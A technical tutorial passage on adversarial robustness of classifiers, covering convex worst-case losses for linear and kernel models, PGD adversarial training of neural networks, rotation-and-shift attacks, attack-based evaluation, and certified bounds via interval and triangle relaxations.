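When S is a norm ball, a linear classifier needs no search at all. Let the attacker change each feature by at most ε. A change δ alters the margin by the sum of the terms y·wⱼ·δⱼ. The lowest value of each term is −ε|wⱼ|, which the attacker reaches by moving feature j the full distance in the harmful direction. The attacker can do this for every feature at once, so

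$$\min_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=y\,(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, the L1 norm is 78.4, which gives the same fall of about 2.4 at a budget of 0.03. The formula lets the attacker push pixels beyond black or white, so for real images it may overstate the damage but never understates it. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove the result for other norms too. If the budget limits Euclidean distance, for example, the attacker removes ε times the Euclidean length of w. For neural networks they obtain only an upper bound on the damage.

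The worst-case hinge loss is therefore max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁), which a convex solver can minimise directly. The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights, but it is inside the hinge, so an example whose margin is still at least 1 after subtracting this term adds nothing to the loss. Khim and Loh point out that applying a penalty to every example, as some related methods do, is needlessly pessimistic when the classifier already withstands every perturbation in the ball on most of the data.

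### What the experiments measured

In their digit experiment, Teo and colleagues trained on 10 to 50 samples of each digit and tested on the standard MNIST test images. They compared three SVMs: one trained on the convex invariance loss with 20 transformations, one trained on the original samples plus all their transformed copies, and one trained on the originals alone. All three used a kernel that scores a new image by its closeness to stored training images, called support vectors. Both SVMs that used transformations were significantly more accurate than the one that didn't. The SVM trained on the convex invariance loss needed about half as many support vectors as the one trained on all the copies, which roughly halves the work of classifying a new image. The small training sets favour any method that uses transformations, because the transformations make up for missing data.

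The spam experiment used 4,000 training emails from one inbox and 7,500 test emails from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words.

| Training loss | Most words the attacker may change | Accuracy on test emails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | none | 74.75% |
| Worst deletion | 14 | 81.73% |
| Worst scaling, between 0.5 and 8 | 10 | 83.71% |

The nine-point gap between the first and last rows is about 670 emails and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻³²). The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues repeats part of the comparison on the same emails, but records only whether a word occurs, not how often, and normalizes each email to the same length. The ordinary SVM then scored 77.20% and the deletion-trained one 86.63%, so worst-case training kept its advantage on this collection when the preprocessing changed. The advantage of scaling-based training over deletion-based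 training is less certain, because it was only 2 points, while the new preprocessing alone raised the deletion result by 4.9.

All these figures are clean accuracies. The test digits were ordinary, and the chapter stresses that nobody altered the test emails. A filter that relies on many words works better when some of them are missing, which helps because vocabulary differs from one inbox to another. However, this benefit does not show how well the filter would withstand an attacker who optimises emails against it after training. The same sorting routine could have computed the spam filters' exact accuracy under the worst scaling of each test email, but Teo and colleagues do not report it.

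Globerson and Roweis tested their classifier by deleting features at random from the test data. They trained it on pairs of easily confused digits, with 50 samples of each digit, and removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. The classifier trained to withstand deletions lost less accuracy than an ordinary SVM. With 50 pixels missing, it was best at telling 4 from 7 when trained to withstand only 25 deletions, presumably because random deletions do less harm than chosen ones. On a spam collection from one author's mailbox, with 185 word features, the advantage disappeared after about 20 deletions, when both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class.

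They also printed the worst deletions their method found. With 50 pixels deleted, a 5 looked much like a 3, and an 8 looked much like a 5. A budget of 50 deletions may therefore be large enough to change the correct label of some images.

### Earlier ways of using known transformations

The simplest alternative is to add transformed copies of the training data, but 20 transformations make the training set 21 times its original size. *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines* (Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik, 1996) proposed transforming only the support vectors, the examples that determine an SVM's decision boundary. A developer trains an SVM, transforms its support vectors and trains again with these "virtual support vectors". *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* (Burges and Schölkopf, 1996) used the method to cut the error rate on 10,000 test digits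 from 1.4% to 1.0%.

The virtual support vector method transforms only the first classifier's support vectors, so the retrained classifier may fail on transformations of other examples. Constraint generation repeats the search for failures after every retraining until it finds no significant ones. Teo and colleagues also object that it is unclear what objective the virtual support vector method minimises, so it gives no bound at the end.

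Other researchers solved the worst-case problem exactly for particular sets. If each input can move anywhere within an ellipsoid, training becomes a second-order cone program, a convex problem whose constraints limit the lengths of vectors. Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space*, say that solving this program takes a lot of computation. If the transformed inputs follow a polynomial curve, which can approximate a rotating image's path, training becomes a semidefinite program, whose unknowns form a matrix. Semidefinite programs are usually even slower to solve. Deletion gives the quadratic program above. The convex invariance loss includes all three sets as special cases, so a general solver can handle any of them if it is given a way to search for the worst transformation. Teo and colleagues expected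 this approach to be considerably faster than semidefinite solvers, but they published no timings.

*Convex Invariance Learning* (Jebara, 2003) describes an earlier method with a similar name. It also limits the allowed transformations and solves a convex problem, but it estimates the transformations jointly with the model. For example, it can shift each image so that all the images line up. These transformations help the model fit, whereas an attacker chooses transformations that cause errors.

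### Where the guarantee stops

The upper bound depends on finding the worst transformation. If the search tries only whole-degree rotations, the computed loss is still convex, but it is a valid upper bound only for those angles.

Finding the worst transformation can be hard even when the training problem is convex. Globerson and Roweis considered an attacker who must delete the same K features from every example. This attacker is weaker than one who chooses separately for each example, and training is still convex in the weights. But the features' contributions can no longer be sorted one example at a time, and Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to identify the worst choice. Sorting also fails with a non-linear kernel, because the effect of deleting one pixel depends on which others are missing. The digit experiment avoided this problem by having only 20 transformations to try.

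Even with an exact search, training protects only against transformations in S, and it can favour weights that are worse against another set. Consider an input with features (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and true label +1. Weights of (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) both give a margin of 2. If the attacker deletes one feature, the margin falls to 0 with the first weights but only to 1.5 with the second, which are spread over four features. If the attacker changes every feature by up to 0.5, the margin falls to 1 with the first weights and to 0 with the second, because the second weights' L1 norm is twice as large.

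Training also controls only the loss on the training examples. For linear classifiers and norm balls, Khim and Loh bound the expected worst-case loss on new inputs by the average worst-case loss on the training examples plus terms that shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The bound assumes that new inputs, before the attacker alters them, come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover a filter trained on one inbox and used on another.

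Assuming a worst-case attacker may also be too pessimistic. The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues says that worst-case training can lower accuracy when no features go missing or the training set is large, and recommends choosing K by its accuracy on held-out data. This works if the held-out data resemble what the classifier will encounter in use. If they contain no attacks, the procedure may select K = 0, which removes the protection. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, instead model a spammer who wants mail to pass the filter but incurs a penalty for altering it. They look for an equilibrium, where neither the defender nor the spammer gains by changing strategy alone, and prove that exactly one exists if the penalties on both sides are strong enough. The defender then has to estimate the spammer's penalty for altering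 mail, which the worst-case approach does not require.

The largest restriction is on the choice of classifier. The upper bound also holds for a neural network, but convexity in the weights does not. Ma and colleagues note more generally that penalising a model for violating a known invariance usually leads to a non-convex problem. When a neural network is trained on its worst transformations, the optimiser is therefore no longer guaranteed to end near the best weights, and the search for the worst transformation is usually no longer exact.

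## Adversarial training of neural networks

Neural networks classify photographs far more accurately than linear classifiers do, so developers want to train them on worst-case inputs even without the guarantees that convexity brings. Adversarial training keeps the worst-case objective and solves it approximately. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the objective as

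$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i'\in S(x_i)}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and S(x) contains every altered version of x that the transformation set allows. The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The inner maximisation searches S(x) for the input with the highest loss, and the minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs it finds.

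### The training loop

For a norm ball that lets each pixel change by at most ε, the usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name comes from a method for minimising, but here the search goes uphill.) One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images and move each one to a random point in its ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
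3. Project back into the set: return any pixel that has moved more than ε to the limit, and keep all pixels between black and white.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and change the weights to lower the loss.

The next batch needs a new search, because the weights have changed and a different input may now be the worst. In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

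$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π is the projection. For small colour photographs, Huang and colleagues use ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. A pixel with brightness 100 on the 256-step scale may then take any value from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the loss rises with brightness, it moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the image reverse the sign of its gradient. Ten steps of 2 are enough to cross the whole range from either end.

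For a linear classifier, a single step of size ε finds the exact worst input. A network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the search takes several smaller steps.

Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although it depends on the weights. This is correct if the search has found the worst input and no other input is equally bad, because a very small change in the weights then changes the maximum loss by the same amount as it changes the loss at that input. If the search has found a different input, the update may lower the loss there and leave the maximum unchanged.

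Each search step needs a forward pass, which computes the network's scores, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Ten search steps plus the weight update take eleven such pairs, whereas ordinary training takes one, so this method requires roughly eleven times as much computation per image.

### What a missed input does to the loss

PGD always returns an input inside S, so the loss it finds cannot exceed the worst-case loss, but it may be much lower. If the worst input has a loss of 2 and the search stops at one with a loss of 0.3, the network is trained as if the example were nearly safe. The convex invariance loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it can only err by being too high.

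Cross-entropy would give a similar upper bound if the search were exact. A network that misclassifies an input gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss there is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An average worst-case loss of 0.07 would therefore prove that an attacker can fool the network on at most about 10% of the training examples. An average of 0.07 found by PGD does not prove this, because the true average may be higher.

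### Gradient search fails on rotations and shifts

How much the search misses depends on the set of transformations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of about 10% of the image's width and height. They used MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift define each transformation. When a rotated pixel lands between grid positions, the program blends its neighbours' colours, so the loss varies smoothly enough to have a gradient with respect to all three.

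They compared three searches. The first took 200 gradient steps from a random start. The second, worst-of-10, drew ten random transformations and kept the one with the highest loss. The third, a grid search, tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
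|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 200 gradient steps to search for a harmful transformation reduced accuracy about as much as applying a single random transformation. Trying ten random transformations reduced it far more, and an attacker can do this without access to the network's weights.

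Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift to find out why gradient search can miss the most damaging transformations. The loss had many low peaks, and gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fool a network also tend to lie in separate stretches, so it might misclassify a photograph rotated by 5 or 20 degrees but not by 12. Earlier experiments had found that searches over pixel changes within a norm ball usually end at similar losses wherever they start, so it matters less which peak they reach.

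Rotating a photograph might reduce accuracy only because it cuts off corners that the network needs. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep every original pixel in view. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

A recent experiment outside classification supports the same conclusion. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tested a system that estimates pose from camera images, under rotations that imitate aircraft turbulence. A gradient attack did no better than random search at any rotation limit from 2 to 30 degrees, even though the angle was the only variable. A global search, which divides the range of angles and concentrates on the promising parts, consistently found worse cases than either.

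### How weak attacks inflate scores

A poor search for adversarial transformations makes a network look more robust than it is. In one of Engstrom and colleagues' tests, an ImageNet network correctly classified 65.96% of unaltered images and 66.05% of images under the gradient attack, which would suggest that it was fully robust. Grid search reduced its accuracy to 32.90%.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) reports the same problem in a network trained with gradient search over rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 91.83% on unaltered images, 89.87% under the gradient attack and 69.74% under the grid search. Testing with the gradient attack alone would have shown a drop of 2 points instead of 22. Refining the grid from 775 transformations to 7,500 lowered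 the accuracy of networks trained with worst-of-10 by about another 2 points, so even the grid search misses some failures.

Gradient search over norm balls usually works well on an ordinary network, but a defence can disable it without making the network any safer. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, a tiny change in a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. An attacker can still fool the network by moving pixels from one level to the next. Random noise inside a defence causes a related problem, because each gradient reflects only one draw of the noise. Huang and colleagues retested a published defence that relied on such noise, using an attack that averages the gradient over many draws, and found that the defence's robust accuracy dropped substantially.

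Researchers therefore combine attacks that fail in different ways. AutoAttack, the usual standard, runs four attacks (*Auto-ART*, 2026). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximize different loss functions. The third searches for the closest input that the classifier labels differently, and the fourth changes random square patches without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models and often found that the original scores were more than 10 points too high.

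AutoAttack also gives only an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that its output doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, so a high score may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is poorly suited to it. They built combinations of attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. They tested the combination for per-pixel budgets on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks, and it matched or exceeded AutoAttack on ten.

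Scionis and colleagues also question the habit of testing at one radius, meaning one limit on the size of the change to an input. Finding the smallest change that fools a network on each input gives its accuracy at every radius, and one network can be more accurate than another at a small radius but less accurate at a larger one. When they varied the radius on CIFAR-10, using Euclidean distance to measure changes, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, all ten defences moved at least two places.

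### Training on the worst of ten

Searching a grid is too slow for training, since 775 forward passes per image would make each round take hundreds of times more computation. Engstrom and colleagues instead trained on the worst of ten random transformations. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, about six times the computation of ordinary training.

The benefit over random transformations was largest on ImageNet. Training on one random transformation per image raised accuracy under the grid from 31.42% to only 32.90%, and reduced clean accuracy from 75.96% to 65.96%. Training on the worst of ten raised grid accuracy to 52.76% and left clean accuracy at 76.14%. On MNIST, random transformations were already enough to reach 95.79% under the grid, and worst-of-10 added less than 2 points. (Adversarial training on a norm ball was no substitute: it left the MNIST network with 1.20%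 under the grid.)

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 with a smaller CIFAR-10 network and added a penalty for changed predictions. At each step, the loss includes λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, here the network's label probabilities for the original and transformed images. They averaged the results over five training runs.

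| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst of 10, with the penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% |
| Rotation-equivariant network, with random rotations | 93.08% | 71.64% |

The penalty removed about a fifth of the errors that remained after worst-of-10 training. It also made the search less important. With the penalty and a single random transformation per image, networks reached 73.50% accuracy under the grid, higher than worst-of-10 training without the penalty, and took much less computation to train. Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images, which somewhat favours the penalised networks, but these networks kept their advantage over a wide range of λ.

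The network in the last row has symmetry built into its layers, so turning the input by 90 degrees turns its internal features the same way. This symmetry does not cover a turn of 10 degrees, and the network scored only 16.85% under the grid when trained without random rotations. With random rotations, it did about as well as an ordinary network given worst-of-10 training, though its design was different and deeper.

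Gradient search was more useful for training than for testing. Training with five gradient steps per image and a similar penalty gave 78.93% accuracy under grid search, the highest CIFAR-10 result among the trained defences in the main comparison. An attack that gives a misleading score can therefore still supply useful training examples, so a developer should choose the training and testing searches separately. The later paper *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) also distinguished between them in its baselines, using grid search only for testing and the worst of k random transformations for both training and testing.

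Engstrom and colleagues also tested a defence applied after training, in which the network classifies several copies of each input, each slightly rotated and shifted at random, and returns the most common answer. On CIFAR-10, adding this to worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under the grid from 69.17% to 77.33%. The defence multiplies running time by the number of copies. It also depends on randomness at test time, and Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, excludes such defences because attacks designed for them often succeed.

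### When robustness need not cost clean accuracy

In the CIFAR-10 table, worst-of-10 training and the penalty both lowered clean accuracy slightly. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best classifier against transformations is also the best on unaltered inputs:

- The transformation sets partition the inputs, meaning that each input belongs to exactly one set. One set might contain all the versions of a particular handwritten 4 at tilts from −15 to 15 degrees.
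- The probability of each label is the same for every input in a set.
- The developer can choose among all classifiers that give the same output throughout each set, and minimises the true expected loss, as if with unlimited data.

Since label probabilities are constant within a set, the best output for one member is the best for all of them. A classifier with the lowest possible ordinary loss can therefore give that output to the whole set without raising its ordinary loss. An attacker then gains nothing by moving an input within the set, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. No classifier can have a worst-case loss below the lowest ordinary loss, so this one minimises both. Any other classifier that minimises the worst-case loss must also have the lowest ordinary loss.

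In practice, a developer does not know where an image lies in its set. The 4 might already be at −15 degrees, so reaching the other end of the set would take a 30-degree rotation. Yang and colleagues therefore search up to 30 degrees in both directions from every image. Some of the rotated images fall outside the set, so training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the theorem.

The results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, fit the theory better than those on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 95.48% with standard training to 96.03% with worst-of-10 and 96.13% with the penalty. House numbers appear at many angles in the photographs, and a small tilt does not change the digit. A network that treats those angles alike can therefore learn more from the same data.

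The theorem does not apply to norm balls, because every input has its own ball and the balls overlap. Suppose that inputs are single numbers and an attacker can change each by up to 1. Sixty per cent of inputs are 0 with label A, and the rest are 0.8 with label B. A boundary at 0.4 classifies every unaltered input correctly, but the attacker can move any input across it, so worst-case accuracy is 0%. The best possible worst-case accuracy is 60%, which a classifier can reach only by labelling everything from −1 to 1 as A. Because that range includes 0.8, accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from 100% to 60%.

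Overlap does not always have this effect. If inputs with different labels are always more than twice the attacker's budget apart, some classifier can label them all correctly, with or without an attacker, but training may not find it.

### Current scores on norm balls

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of clean accuracy in 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, which tests networks with AutoAttack. The most robust network in each category dates from 2024 and uses MeanSparse, which simplifies the internal features of an already trained network. The last column gives the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

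| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

These networks led RobustBench when Bunzel compared them in July 2026, but networks that nobody has submitted may do better. The ImageNet budget is half the main CIFAR-10 budget, so the scores do not show which dataset is harder to defend.

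Part of the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel compared networks of exactly the same design, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both with per-pixel budgets. The ImageNet figure may understate the gap because the ordinary networks were trained with their original recipes instead of later, improved ones. A few robust networks are almost as accurate on clean images as their ordinary counterparts, and one on ImageNet was 0.39 points more accurate.

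More data and longer training have raised robust accuracy considerably. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit: robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. The most effective remedy so far uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, to produce millions of extra training images. The generator in this recipe learns from the same CIFAR-10 training images as the classifier, so it adds no new photographs. Huang and colleagues collected these results for a budget of 8/255:

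| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/2) | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |

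An epoch is nominally one pass through the training data, and the two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width. The first million generated images came with a gain of about 8 points. Using twenty times as many images and three times as many epochs then added 3.4 points for the same network. The last two rows change both the network and the data, so they do not show how much each contributed. With ten search steps per image, 2,000 epochs of adversarial training takes about as much compute as 22,000 epochs of ordinary training on the same network.

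Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model. This raised the vision transformer's accuracy to 95.13% on unaltered images, which is higher than the MeanSparse network's, and to 72.03% under attack, which is lower. The transformer scored 91.74% at a budget of 2/255, so most of its failures at 8/255 need changes larger than 2/255. On ImageNet, their most robust network reached 76.30% clean accuracy and 56.42% robust accuracy at 4/255. Training on 4 million generated images contributed 5 points of that robust accuracy, and matching the diffusion model's features contributed another 2.

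### Choosing between the convex loss and adversarial training

If S is a short finite list, either method can search it exactly. With the 20 transformations of digit images from Teo and colleagues' experiment, a program runs a network on all 21 versions of each image, including the original, and trains on the worst one. This takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training if forward and backward passes take equal time. Testing all 21 versions of every test image then gives the network's exact worst-case accuracy on that list, but doesn't guarantee that training found the best weights.

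| | Convex invariance loss | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Any set whose worst member a program can find | Any set in which a program can find damaging members |
| Search | Exact for short lists, word edits and other sets with a suitable structure | Usually approximate: gradient steps for norm balls, random samples for rotations |
| Model class | Linear and kernel classifiers | Neural networks |
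| Direction of error | Overstates the number of mistakes an attacker can cause | Understates the worst-case loss if the search misses the worst input |
| Cost | One search per example on each pass, plus a convex solver | About 6 times ordinary training for worst-of-10, about 11 times for ten gradient steps |
| Guarantee | Weights close to the best possible, and an upper bound on training errors under S | None from training itself; exact testing is possible if S is a short list |

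The convex loss is the better choice when a linear or kernel classifier is accurate enough on clean data and the program can find the worst transformation exactly. For example, in a spam filter that counts words, sorting finds the worst edits, and the solver's answer does not depend on its starting point. For photographs, adversarial training is usually better, because a bound on a linear classifier's errors is of little use if the classifier is often wrong on clean data.

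A developer can also combine the two by retraining only the last layer of a trained network. The scores are then linear in that layer's weights, so the convex invariance loss is convex in those weights, and a finite list of transformations can still be searched exactly. But retraining the last layer cannot help if the earlier layers have discarded the information needed to tell a rotated 4 from a 9.

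## Convex upper bounds on a neural network's worst-case loss

PGD returns the highest loss it finds, and a better search might find a higher one. To rule that out, a defender needs an upper bound on the loss over the whole norm ball. The exact maximum is NP-hard to compute, but computing a looser bound can take little more time than running the network twice.

The methods below compute lower bounds on the difference between the correct label's score and each wrong label's score over all transformations in the fixed set. If all the bounds are positive, no transformation in the set can cause a misclassification. Together, the bounds give an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

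### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range of values for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. It starts from the pixels: with a budget of 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 has a range from 0.4 to 0.6. A linear layer then multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. If the input ranges have centres μ and radii r (half their widths), the output ranges have

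$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The second formula assumes that every input moves in the direction that changes the output most. For a single linear layer this is exact, and gives the same ε‖w‖₁ term as for a linear classifier.

Most of these networks then apply a ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. This function never decreases, so if z lies between l and u, the output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The program repeats both steps until it reaches the leads. It can start from any box that contains all the permitted inputs, so the method also applies to rotations if a box can enclose every rotated image.

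Interval bounds are valid but often too wide. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so its maximum is 1. Interval bounds put each ReLU's output between 0 and 1, and therefore the sum between 0 and 2. A sum of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1, but the method doesn't rule this out because it bounds each output separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x.

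### The triangle relaxation

A tighter bound keeps track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. If l is at least 0, the output is simply z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. The difficult case is an unstable unit, for which l is below 0 and u is above 0. Its graph is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then rises to (u, u). Since this graph is convex, it never goes above the straight line between its endpoints. That line rises by u over a distance of u − l, so

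$$\max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The output is also at least 0 and at least z. These three conditions define a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

In the example, both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1. The upper line is (x + 1)/2 for the first and (−x + 1)/2 for the second. The two lines sum to 1 for every x, so the linear bound equals the true maximum.

The triangle relaxation is not always exact. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) is 0 for negative x and −x for positive x, so its maximum on the same range is 0. The interval bound is 1. The triangle bound is 0.5, because at x = 0 the relaxation allows the first unit to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0.

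### A linear program and its dual

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) used the triangle to bound whole networks. It expressed the search for the smallest lead as a linear program, which minimises a linear objective under linear constraints. The variables are the changed input and the values of all the units. The constraints keep the input inside the ball, enforce each linear layer exactly, and keep each ReLU inside its triangle. If the minimum lead is positive for every wrong label, the prediction has a certificate.

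Solving one such program per wrong label for every image would be far too slow for training. However, every linear program has a dual, a second program whose feasible solutions all bound the optimal value of the first. Here, each of them gives a lower bound on the smallest lead, so there is no need to find the best one.

Wong and Kolter showed that a feasible solution comes from a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, much like the pass that computes gradients. The pass starts at the lead and multiplies by each layer's weights in reverse order. At each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the unit is always on, by 0 if it is always off, and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable. The resulting bound is

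$$J=-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^{\top}b_i\;-\;x^{\top}\hat\nu_1\;-\;\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1\;+\;\sum_{\text{unstable units}} l\,\max(0,\nu)$$

ν is the value that the backward pass assigns to each unit, ν̂₁ contains its values at the pixels, and bᵢ is the bias vector of layer i. The first two terms give the lead on the unaltered image when each ReLU is replaced by its multiplier. The third term subtracts what the attacker can gain by changing the pixels, as in a linear classifier. The last term lowers the bound further for each unstable unit, because l is negative for these units.

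For example, suppose the lead is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the original x is 0 and the budget is 1. Both units are unstable and have a multiplier of 0.5. Their effects on the pixel cancel, so the third term is 0. Each unit contributes −1 × 0.5 to the last term, which gives J = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. This proves the prediction is safe, while interval bounds give 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and fail to prove it.

The formula needs l and u for every unit. The program computes them by applying the same method to each layer in turn, using the ranges from earlier layers. This step takes the most computation because it requires one pass for each input dimension and another for each unstable unit.

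### Training on the bound

If Jⱼ is the lower bound on the correct label's lead over label j, the cross-entropy loss anywhere in the ball is at most

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-J_j}\Big)$$

Wong and Kolter call this the robust loss. In the two-label example, it is 0.47 using the triangle and 0.97 using intervals, and the true worst-case loss is also 0.47. With more labels, the bound can be loose for another reason, because it takes the worst input for each wrong label separately, while a real attacker has to choose one input for all of them.

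Training minimises the average robust loss by gradient descent on the weights. For fixed weights, the relaxation gives a convex region that contains the values the units can take. The loss is still not convex in the weights, because the region changes with them and weights in successive layers multiply each other.

Even a network with two weights can have a worst-case loss that is not convex in its weights. Let its score be s = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), with x = 1, a budget of 0.1 and a true label of −1, so that the loss, log(1 + eˢ), rises with the score. With weights (w₁, w₂) of (2, 0) or (0, 2), the worst score is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Halfway between them, at (1, 1), the worst score is 1.1 and the loss is 1.39, whereas a convex loss could not exceed 0.69 there. Gradient descent can therefore stop at poor weights, unlike the solver for the convex invariance loss. Wong and Kolter found that training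 on MNIST sometimes got stuck, but that the failed runs succeeded when the budget started at 0.05 and rose gradually to 0.1.

They tested a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images of the same size. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.1.

| Images and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
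|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.93% | 18.32% | 0% |
| MNIST, robust loss | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 90.64% | 18.15% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust loss | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |

For the MNIST network trained on the robust loss, worst-case accuracy must lie between 94.18% and 95.89%. Robust training lowered clean accuracy only slightly on digits but by 12 points on clothing. The MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, and Wong and Kolter estimate that their method takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Later methods did better. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reports 97.95% certified accuracy at the same perturbation limit, using units that compute distances instead of weighted sums.

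The bound can also check an unlabelled input, using the predicted label in place of the true one. If all the bounds on the leads are positive, the input cannot be a misclassified version, altered within the budget, of an image that the network classifies correctly. The check flags every such attack, but it also flags some harmless inputs.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

Each layer's ranges depend on the ranges before it, so errors accumulate. Suppose every layer computes 2(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) − 1 from the previous layer's output, starting with x between −1 and 1. The true output stays between −1 and 1 at every layer, but the interval bound's upper end rises to 3 after one layer, 7 after two and 2,047 after ten. The triangle gives the correct upper limit of 1 at every layer because it is exact for the sum of these two ReLUs.

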